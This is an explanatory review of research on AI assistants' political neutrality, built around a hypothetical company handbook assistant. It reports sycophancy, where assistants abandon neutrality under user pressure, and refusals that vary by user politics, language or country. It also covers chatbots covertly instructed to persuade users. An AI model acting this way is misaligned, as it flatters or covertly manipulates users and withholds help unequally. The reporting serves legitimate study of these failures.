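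The company can measure the shift with the method Graham and colleagues used. It would ask the assistant a few dozen contested questions before and after fine-tuning, some open-ended and some forced-choice, and calculate the difference between the average scores. If the answers shifted, it could return to the original model and put the handbook in the prompt instead. This would leave the weights unchanged, but the company would still have to test the result, since five left-leaning answers in a prompt were enough to change what GPT-4.1 wrote about crime.

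## Whether abstention survives pressure, another language or a new version

By testing its handbook assistant before launch, the company learns how it answers a particular set of questions, in one language, on one day. Employees will argue with it, mention their politics, write to it in Polish, and go on using it after the developer has replaced the underlying model. An assistant that declined to judge the diversity targets in the test may judge them in any of these situations. Sometimes the model has failed to follow a rule that its developer still wants it to follow, and sometimes the developer has changed the rule. Outsiders often can't tell which.

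### Arguments in the prompt

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) examined how models respond when a prompt contains other people's arguments, as happens when an assistant searches the web before answering. It used 107 debates from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, and about a thousand human-written arguments. The subjects ranged from gun control to whether golf is a sport. Five models answered questions on all 107 debates, and four more models answered questions on the ten most divisive. The models were always instructed to choose A or B. The prompts contained no arguments, arguments from one side only, three from one side and one from the other, or equal numbers from both.

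When the prompts had no arguments, most models almost always picked a side. The exception was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic has since replaced. It declined to choose in 83 per cent of attempts on gun control, 74 per cent on reparations for slavery and 38 per cent on abortion. When the prompts included arguments, it almost never declined, even if the arguments were evenly balanced.

Balanced arguments give a model no obvious reason to prefer either side, so persuasion is an unlikely explanation. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to decline questions about its political views. If so, it may have learned to recognise a bare request for an opinion but not one accompanied by many quoted arguments. Nobody has tested this, but it fits the evidence that models trained to refuse one kind of request often fail to refuse another.

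The result is old and comes from a forced choice, but it matters for a handbook assistant because such assistants usually find the relevant passages of the handbook and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The model therefore receives a question about the diversity targets together with the company's case for them. One-sided arguments had large effects in the study. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues, but it favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97 per cent of the time after reading only arguments against it. A company that tested its assistant with bare questions would miss both problems.

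### Five rounds of questions or argument

Employees who get a balanced summary can also push back on it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 assistants respond to such pressure, using a benchmark they built called LLM-BIAS-BENCH. It covers 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including abortion, a wealth tax, the existence of God and six matters of scientific consensus. Another AI model plays the user for five rounds of conversation. On each topic, one simulated user supports a claim, one opposes it and one is undecided.

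In *direct probing*, the user asks for the assistant's opinion and presses harder each time. In *indirect probing*, the user never asks for an opinion. A supporter or opponent argues their side with growing force, while an undecided user explores both sides and presses the assistant to weigh them. A judge model then labels the assistant's last reply as agreement, disagreement, neutrality or refusal. If the assistant agrees with both the supporter and the opponent, its replies on that topic count as sycophantic.

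The median assistant was sycophantic on 50 per cent of topics when users asked direct questions and 79 per cent when they argued persistently. The table gives results for seven of the 13. A "steady position" means the assistant took the same side with at least two of the three users and didn't take the opposite side with the third.

| Assistant | Sycophantic, direct | Sycophantic, indirect | Steady position, direct | Steady position, indirect |
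|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 50% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 32% | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 79% | 89% | 21% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 21% | 3% |

The assistants sided with users sooner when users argued than when they asked direct questions. In a sample of about 300 conversations, 22 per cent of first replies to direct questions matched the user's side, rising to 71 per cent by the fifth reply. Models typically began by saying that an AI has no personal opinions, then dropped this position when pressed. When users argued, 41 per cent of first replies and 78 per cent of last replies matched their side. A company that tests only the first reply to a direct question will therefore see its assistant when it is least likely to take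 a side.

Nogueira and colleagues single out Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 as the assistants that resisted argument, and conclude that training can prevent this kind of sycophancy. But both models mostly kept to a position of their own instead of abstaining. On about a fifth of the topics, Haiku also contradicted users on both sides when they argued. No assistant except Haiku can have stayed neutral with all three users on more than about 5 per cent of topics. Most of the topics call for neutrality, though some, such as whether the Earth is round, do not.

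The assistants also gave up neutrality easily. Even with an undecided user who never asked for an opinion, they finished neutral on only 55 of the 494 combinations of assistant and topic. Three different models then played users arguing for each side on those 55, and the assistants ended up on the user's side in 77 to 84 per cent of conversations. When an assistant had taken a side, users who argued for the opposite one changed its verdict in 59 to 71 per cent of conversations. The strongest arguer did clearly better than the others against assistants with a position, but only slightly better against neutral ones.

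This suggests that abstention is less stable than an opinion, though the comparison is imperfect. The neutral and committed cases involved different topics, and moving from neutral to one side is a smaller change than switching sides. The judge also counted concessions as agreement, but an assistant can concede that a user has argued well without taking a side. Even so, an employee who spends five messages attacking the targets and then reads "You've built a strong argument" may take it as agreement.

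When the researchers ran the same conversations twice, they got the same verdict 79 per cent of the time. The result on a single topic is therefore weak evidence about a model, but the totals are much more reliable. The assistants were tested in ordinary conversations, without a company's instructions to withhold a verdict. Such instructions might help them hold out longer, which the company could check by running the same five rounds on its own product.

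### Who is asking

An assistant may also abstain with some people and not with others. To detect this, Timoneda's audit assigned the scripted users' political identities at random, with 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and identity. Timoneda preregistered the main analysis, meaning that the plan was on public record before data collection began. The audit sorts behaviour on each topic into five types:

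- An *engager* answers most users and moves towards what each of them thinks.
- A *fixed-position* system answers most users and tells them all the same thing.
- An *abstainer* declines to take a side with nearly everyone.
- A *selective abstainer* takes a side with some users and declines with others, depending on their politics.
- A *conditional engager* usually declines, but moves towards the user when it does answer.

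Averages that count each refusal as the midpoint can hide these differences. Suppose a conditional engager answers a fifth of the time, scoring 8 out of 10 with liberals and 2 with conservatives. If each refusal counts as 5, its average is 5.6 with liberals and 4.4 with conservatives. Its overall average is 5, the same as for a system that never answers.

The table shows the results on abortion, on a scale from 0 (should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (should be legal in all cases). As elsewhere in the audit, a balanced summary without a verdict counts as declining. The last column gives the lowest and highest average scores among the groups of users, counting only answers that took a side.

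| System | Type | Declined to take a side | Range of group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Engager | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Conditional engager | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Conditional engager | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | Conditional engager | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Selective abstainer | 92% | Too few answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | Abstainer | 100% | No answers |

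Claude took a side in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5 per cent or less of its answers to any other group. Some of those answers to conservatives favoured legal abortion and others opposed it, so Claude wasn't simply telling them what they wanted to hear. Only 65 of its answers to users who had revealed a view took a side, so the evidence about which side it favoured is weak, but the difference between groups in how often it took one is clear. Anthropic's stated policy is to treat political viewpoints alike, so this looks like a failure. The company's paired-request test would probably miss it, because the test varies the request but not the person making it.

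GPT-5.5 in effect told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but gave strongly conservative users a compromise. This is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule that its models keep an objective point of view unless the user asks for something else. The scripted users asked for a direct answer without saying which one they wanted.

Gemma was the only system that declined every time users asked for its position on abortion, and it also declined every time when they went on to ask about gun control. But before the main question, while users were still describing their views, its replies to strong liberals leaned liberal, reaching 7.03 on the abortion scale before returning to about 5. Gemma also abstained on climate change, where it shouldn't have because the scientific question is settled. It declined to take a position in nearly half of its answers to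 sceptics but hardly ever with anyone else.

DeepSeek and Mistral showed more of a leaning before the main question. By the user's last remark about abortion, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals. When it later declined to say whether abortion should be legal, many users had already read a reply that supported their view. This part of the analysis was exploratory and not preregistered, but it suggests that a test that scores only the answer to the contested question can miss support given earlier in the conversation. For example, it would miss an assistant that spends four messages sympathising with an employee's complaints about diversity targets and then declines to judge the targets.

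Some systems did stay consistent under pressure. On Catalan independence, Claude declined 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the user's politics. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and non-sceptics the same answer, and all six systems condemned Nazism even to a sympathetic user. Grok was the exception on climate, where between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. A system's behaviour on one topic therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another, even when both are contested.

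Two of the six AI systems in the audit also scored the answers. The main results held with either judge alone, and their scores agreed fairly well with a human coder's.

### Another language

The largest differences between languages are in refusals. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked several chatbots about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. According to Timoneda, they found that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. It refused in Russian even when Google's search engine would have supplied the information.

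It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Bard's refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked data from the Russian technology company Yandex, had come from the Russian authorities. Google wasn't necessarily following those guidelines, since a cautious filter for political topics could produce similar results. When Urman and Makhortykh later tested Bard's successor, Gemini, it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed. The additional restrictions could have come from an unannounced policy or from a filter that caught too much. Either way, Russian speakers lost access to facts as well as opinions, which is a serious drawback of avoiding a verdict this way.

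A smaller audit described in the Kyiv Independent found the reverse pattern in Yandex's assistant, Alice. Asked about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine, Alice refused to answer 86 per cent of the time in English, while in Russian 86 per cent of its responses endorsed Kremlin propaganda. The author thinks the refusals in English are strategic. That may be right, but seven questions can't establish a motive. Still, someone who tested Alice only in English would have found an assistant that mostly declined to answer.

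Whether a model refuses can depend on the country a request is about, as well as the language the request is written in. In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, models refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical flyers, poems and other material about countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 per cent of those about permissive countries.

How often models answer neutrally has also varied with language. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) gave three models 353 opinions on subjects such as abortion and feminism, attributed each to "one of my friends", and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 328 of them in English but on only 184 in Arabic. GPT-4o mini was most neutral in Portuguese and least neutral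 in Arabic. Developers have replaced all three models, so the figures mainly serve as a warning against testing only in English.

The largest recent study, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), examines the wording of neutral text. Eleven models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and trained a simple classifier to separate each model's arguments for and against. They then used the classifier to see where the neutral passages fell between the two. If a model's neutral text on immigration is close to its supportive text in German but not in English, its neutral point differs between the two languages.

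Most of the variation in neutral points, 88 per cent, was between passages on the same topic, by the same model, in the same language, mostly because the requests were worded differently. The other 12 per cent was systematic. Language accounted for 62 per cent of that systematic part, the topic for 26 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent. Language therefore explains about 7 per cent of the total variation, which is small for any single answer but could matter to a company whose assistant writes thousands of them.

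No language leaned consistently one way. In all 11 models, neutral text about public transport was much closer to the supporting case in Chinese than in Portuguese. On most other topics, that gap narrowed or reversed. The shifts were similar enough across models that the average of ten predicted the eleventh fairly well, so a company whose staff in São Paulo and Shanghai get differently slanted summaries can't expect to solve the problem by changing supplier. Some models were steadier than others, though. Language explained 5 per cent of the total variation for Gemini 3 Flash, the steadiest, and nearly 13 per cent for Solar Pro 3.

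A shift in the neutral point doesn't necessarily mean that the neutral text has shifted politically. The researchers measured each neutral passage against one-sided text by the same model in the same language, so a milder case against immigration in Thai could move the neutral point even if the neutral text stayed the same. Translation may also account for part of the effect. An AI model translated the short phrases that made up the requests, only once for each language. Swapping one near-synonym for another, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point more than half as far as changing the language did. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of their particular translations.

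### A new release

Developers update their models often, and a company that gets its model over the internet may find that an update changes how its assistant handles contested questions. Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. The scores below come from one AI judge instead of two, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones. Every row except the last covers only answers that took a side.

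| | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal users | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative users | 0 (two answers only) | 0.8 |
| Everyone, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 moved a long way towards users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 did so only with conservatives, although the last row makes the two releases look similar. They also abstained differently. Grok 3 took a side in at most 8 per cent of its answers until the user had pressed twice, and then did so mostly with liberals. Grok 4.3 took a side straight away with a third of strongly liberal users, and by the second press it was doing so with 62 per cent of moderate conservatives.

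This could be a change of policy. xAI's leaders have presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they consider too progressive, and the new release leans in the direction that aim would suggest. But retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally, and Timoneda does not identify the cause. The earlier conversations were not part of the preregistered study and cover only one topic.

Published rules make it easier to tell a deliberate change from a fault. If OpenAI revises its Model Spec and its next model starts answering a kind of question that the old one declined, the change is probably deliberate. If the behaviour changes but the rules don't, the company has good reason to report a fault. Rules can't settle every case. According to Timoneda, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

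The handbook company can partly protect itself by staying on a fixed version while the developer offers one, and by repeating its tests before moving to the next. It needs to save the full conversations as well as the scores before the old model disappears, because an average can stay almost the same while the assistant starts answering different people. Nobody can now ask Grok 3 a new question, and the comparison was possible only because the February conversations had been kept.

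## What abstention does for the people who ask

An assistant that withholds its verdict from everyone, in every language, could still serve its users badly. An employee who asks whether her company's diversity targets are fair might find a balanced summary evasive, be swayed by it despite its balance, or learn less from it than from a frank opinion. Many experiments with human participants bear on these possibilities, but most tested assistants that take sides.

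### Which answers readers prefer

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant*, had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Across 180,126 assessments, readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes one answer, in which an Alibaba model called for ending the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning.

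The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance", and one from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides. Readers found the neutral answers less slanted, better and easier to trust, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models again. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. Readers may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the responses to the neutral instruction, which the researchers controlled.

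The employee would therefore probably prefer a fair summary to a slanted one. But the researchers didn't test refusals, so we can't infer that she would accept one. Comparing two written answers is also different from needing help with one's own question.

### Experiments on changing people's minds

In the largest experiments, researchers told models to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports these experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on agreement remained a month later.

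Models persuaded best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Strategies that produced more checkable claims changed people's views more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Removing an assistant's verdict may therefore leave much of its influence intact, because the facts it still supplies can persuade people.

Lin and colleagues told chatbots to support one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. According to the Spokesman-Review, roughly one voter in ten in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, said the conversation had won them over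 to the chatbot's candidate. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to models that covertly sought signatures for real British petitions made people more likely to sign.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues gave the model a political slant without telling it to persuade anyone. They added hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" and had people discuss obscure topics with it, including covenant marriage, on which few had firm opinions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that the slanted models changed people's opinions, and that noticing the slant did not protect them from it.

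Three experiments allow a closer look at what the instructions contribute:

- Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Some models had instructions to argue one side and others had none.
- Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model had instructions to hold one of these positions, or no position. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI. The whole sample was 616 people.
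- Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general assistant to use in daily life. For one group, it slipped in arguments against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

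The table converts the results to a common scale of 0 to 100. The questions, countries and control groups differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Experiment | What researchers told the model | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade with facts and evidence | 10.6 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Be as persuasive as possible | 8.3 |
| Velez and colleagues | Argue against the user's view in one conversation | about 12 |
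| Velez and colleagues | Slip in arguments over eight weeks | about 1 |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Hold that feminism hasn't gone far enough | 9.6 |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Hold that feminism has gone too far | 3.8 |
| Frantzi and colleagues | No position | 3.7, towards "not far enough" |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Argue one side | More than 10, compared with no instruction |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | No instruction | None detected |

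### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Much of the influence clearly comes from instructions to argue a side. Across all conversations, Aldahoul's group found an average shift of 3.5 points towards the model's own position, but the models instructed to argue a side produced that shift. Without such instructions, the same models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest shift the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This should reassure a company worried that a model's ordinary leanings will influence its staff.

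Frantzi's result is less comforting, because GPT-4o moved people towards "not far enough" even when it was assigned no position. The topic may explain the difference. GPT-4o argued the feminist side much more fluently than the other, and an average over many issues could hide a shift on a single issue where a model leans strongly. Frantzi and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". In 73 per cent of the conversations without an assigned position, the model introduced facts or examples that the participant hadn't mentioned. People who started out disagreeing with it moved further.

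The model flattered or deferred to people in nearly all of these conversations. Flattery and deference were associated with people enjoying the conversation more and feeling that the model agreed with them, but not with changes in their opinions. An employee's satisfaction with an assistant is therefore poor evidence of whether it has influenced her.

Reading a short text can also affect people's political views. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, people who read default chatbot summaries of history ended up slightly more liberal than people who read Wikipedia's text, with average scores of 3.57 and 3.47. Wikipedia served as the comparison, but it isn't necessarily neutral.

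### Influence that people might welcome

Good evidence ought to change people's opinions, as Stray points out, so an assistant that changes none hasn't necessarily protected anyone's judgment. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used deliberative polls as a standard to try to distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts. Organisers ask for the participants' opinions before and after.

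The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models about proposals from four earlier polls. The models were not instructed to persuade. A control group talked to the models about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views, and the average shifts tended to go in the same direction as in the polls. The control group's shifts showed no such pattern.

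This doesn't contradict Aldahoul's null result, because Aldahoul's group looked for movement towards the model's position, whereas Hewitt's looked for any movement and compared its direction with the polls. People can learn a good deal from an assistant and change their minds without moving closer to its position.

The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the AI conversations left it about the same. An employee who reads a fair summary of the critics' case still hasn't heard it from a colleague who believes it. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar shifts in opinion don't necessarily come from similar reasoning.

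### Passing remarks in everyday use

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence about everyday use, because participants chose what to talk about. They had used the assistant for four weeks before the hidden persuasion began. The researchers had picked basic income partly because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the targeted group had encountered a mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end.

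Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The subject came up rarely, as Velez and colleagues emphasise, but that explains only part of the difference. If the assistant had no effect on people who never saw a mention, its effect on those who did was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a whole conversation on the subject.

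This is reassuring for a general assistant, because few people raise any particular political topic and an assistant that kept bringing one up would annoy its users. It is less reassuring for the handbook assistant, whose users do raise the subject. An employee who asks about diversity targets has already started the kind of conversation in which a model that argues for one side can change people's views a great deal.

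### What people lose when an assistant stays silent

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), by a group that included the UK AI Security Institute, reports a survey of 2,499 people in Britain. Up to 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for political information in the week before the 2024 election. People learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web, so someone who is refused an answer may lose only a little time if they then run a search. If they give up, they go without the information, as does an employee who never takes her question to human resources.

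People lose more from abstention when the assistant could have corrected a mistake. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than the open conversation in their own study had on opinions about basic income. An assistant that wouldn't contradict anyone would not provide this benefit.

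Balance can also misinform, because giving two sides equal space suggests that the evidence is evenly split. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the answer to each individual. Google quickly fixed this. Hall uses the case to argue that a model should set out the main positions and trade-offs when values compete or the evidence is mixed, but give the answer when the evidence is overwhelming.

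The same applies to ordinary questions. If personnel records show that women's share of senior posts rose from 22 to 31 per cent, an employee who asks whether it has gone up needs those two figures rather than a report that her colleagues disagree.

### Criticism of leaders and questions about rights

Refusing to answer does more damage when only some people are refused. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in July 2026, reported on the Oversight Board's study of ten commercial models. Claude would write a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles, but it declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The board made seven kinds of request, including requests for limericks and reasons to join a protest, in English as a user in Australia. Overall, the models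 were much more likely to criticise authorities in countries that permit such criticism.

Together, these refusals help leaders who already punish their critics, though a developer might defend each one as a way of staying out of politics. Someone in Brisbane who wants a leaflet for a protest against the Chinese government breaks no Australian law, yet gets less help than someone who wants one for a protest against the British government. The board couldn't establish why, but suggested that the models had absorbed a bias from their training data or that companies had weighed legal risks. A company that wanted to avoid taking sides would have to refuse both requests or grant both, and granting both is far more useful to the people asking.

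In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) found a similar inequality in answers about human rights. They gave seven models 4,738 prompts that were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and covered 205 national and stateless groups. They counted an answer as *hedging* if it raised an opposing view instead of taking a position, and separately recorded whether it affirmed the right. One model said that a persecuted minority should have the right to return to its country, and cited international law. When asked the same question about people from another country, it described "complex historical, ethical, and political considerations" and gave arguments against.

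In four of the seven models, hedging and failure to affirm depended significantly on which group the question was about. The group's identity predicted these responses better than conflict, statelessness or national wealth, and rewording the prompts didn't remove the pattern. Javed and colleagues think hedging is suitable for subjective questions but wrong for human rights, which apply to everyone. Even people who think the scope of some rights is disputable can't easily justify affirming a right for one group and treating it as debatable for another.

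These cases add to the usual harm of over-refusal. Unfair silence may be harder to notice than an unfair opinion. A user who reads an argument for one side can look for the other, but someone who asks for a pamphlet supporting one side and gets a polite refusal has no reason to suspect that the assistant would have written one for the other.

### Labels and warnings

If an assistant's opinions do influence people, a warning might protect them without requiring the assistant to withhold its views. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults in July 2026, just before an EU rule took effect requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Everyone talked to a chatbot that was secretly instructed to win support for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and the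 third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI notice. The notice probably failed to reduce the effect because at least 98 per cent of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. When the chatbot's aim was disclosed, support rose by only 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. Most of them had to read only one such disclosure, though, and its effect might fade with repetition.

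Simpler warnings may work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a persuasive conversation offers some protection. But Fisher's participants who noticed a slant themselves were no better protected, so a warning may help because it comes first or because it explains what the chatbot is trying to do.

Warnings that a chatbot is biased can also make people less receptive to accurate corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception that each of them held. The conversations reduced misconceptions in every group, but by 28 per cent less among people who had been warned in a short message that the model was biased against their party. The warning also reduced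 their trust in AI.

Such a disclosure is harder to write when the lean comes from training. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. The handbook company may not know which way its model leans on diversity targets, and models seldom offer a view of their own when they criticise a user's position.

### Refusal, summary or stated opinion

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive a refusal, a balanced summary or an openly stated opinion on the same question, so they don't show which of the three leaves people best informed or which one people would choose to use again. Frantzi and colleagues came fairly close by comparing a model with no assigned position to models that held one, but they had no refusal group and didn't require any of the models to give both sides.

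A smaller experiment in the study by Velez and colleagues compared a balanced answer with a slanted one. In the third week, before the hidden persuasion began, they asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It took a favourable view with some people and weighed the benefits against the drawbacks with the rest. The favourable version left people 0.168 standard deviations more positive about social media than the balanced version, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is direct evidence that balance affects people's views on a subject when they are discussing that subject. But the assistant didn't say it was giving an opinion, so people had less chance to discount it than if it had said "I think" and listed its reasons.

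A fuller experiment would add two conditions, one in which the assistant gives that honest opinion and one in which it refuses to give any. Opinion change alone would be a poor measure, since a refusal would probably score best by teaching people nothing that could change their minds. The researchers could also ask participants to state the strongest argument on each side and explain why they hold their final opinion. A follow-up a few days later would show whether the people who got a refusal had looked for an answer elsewhere or dropped the question.
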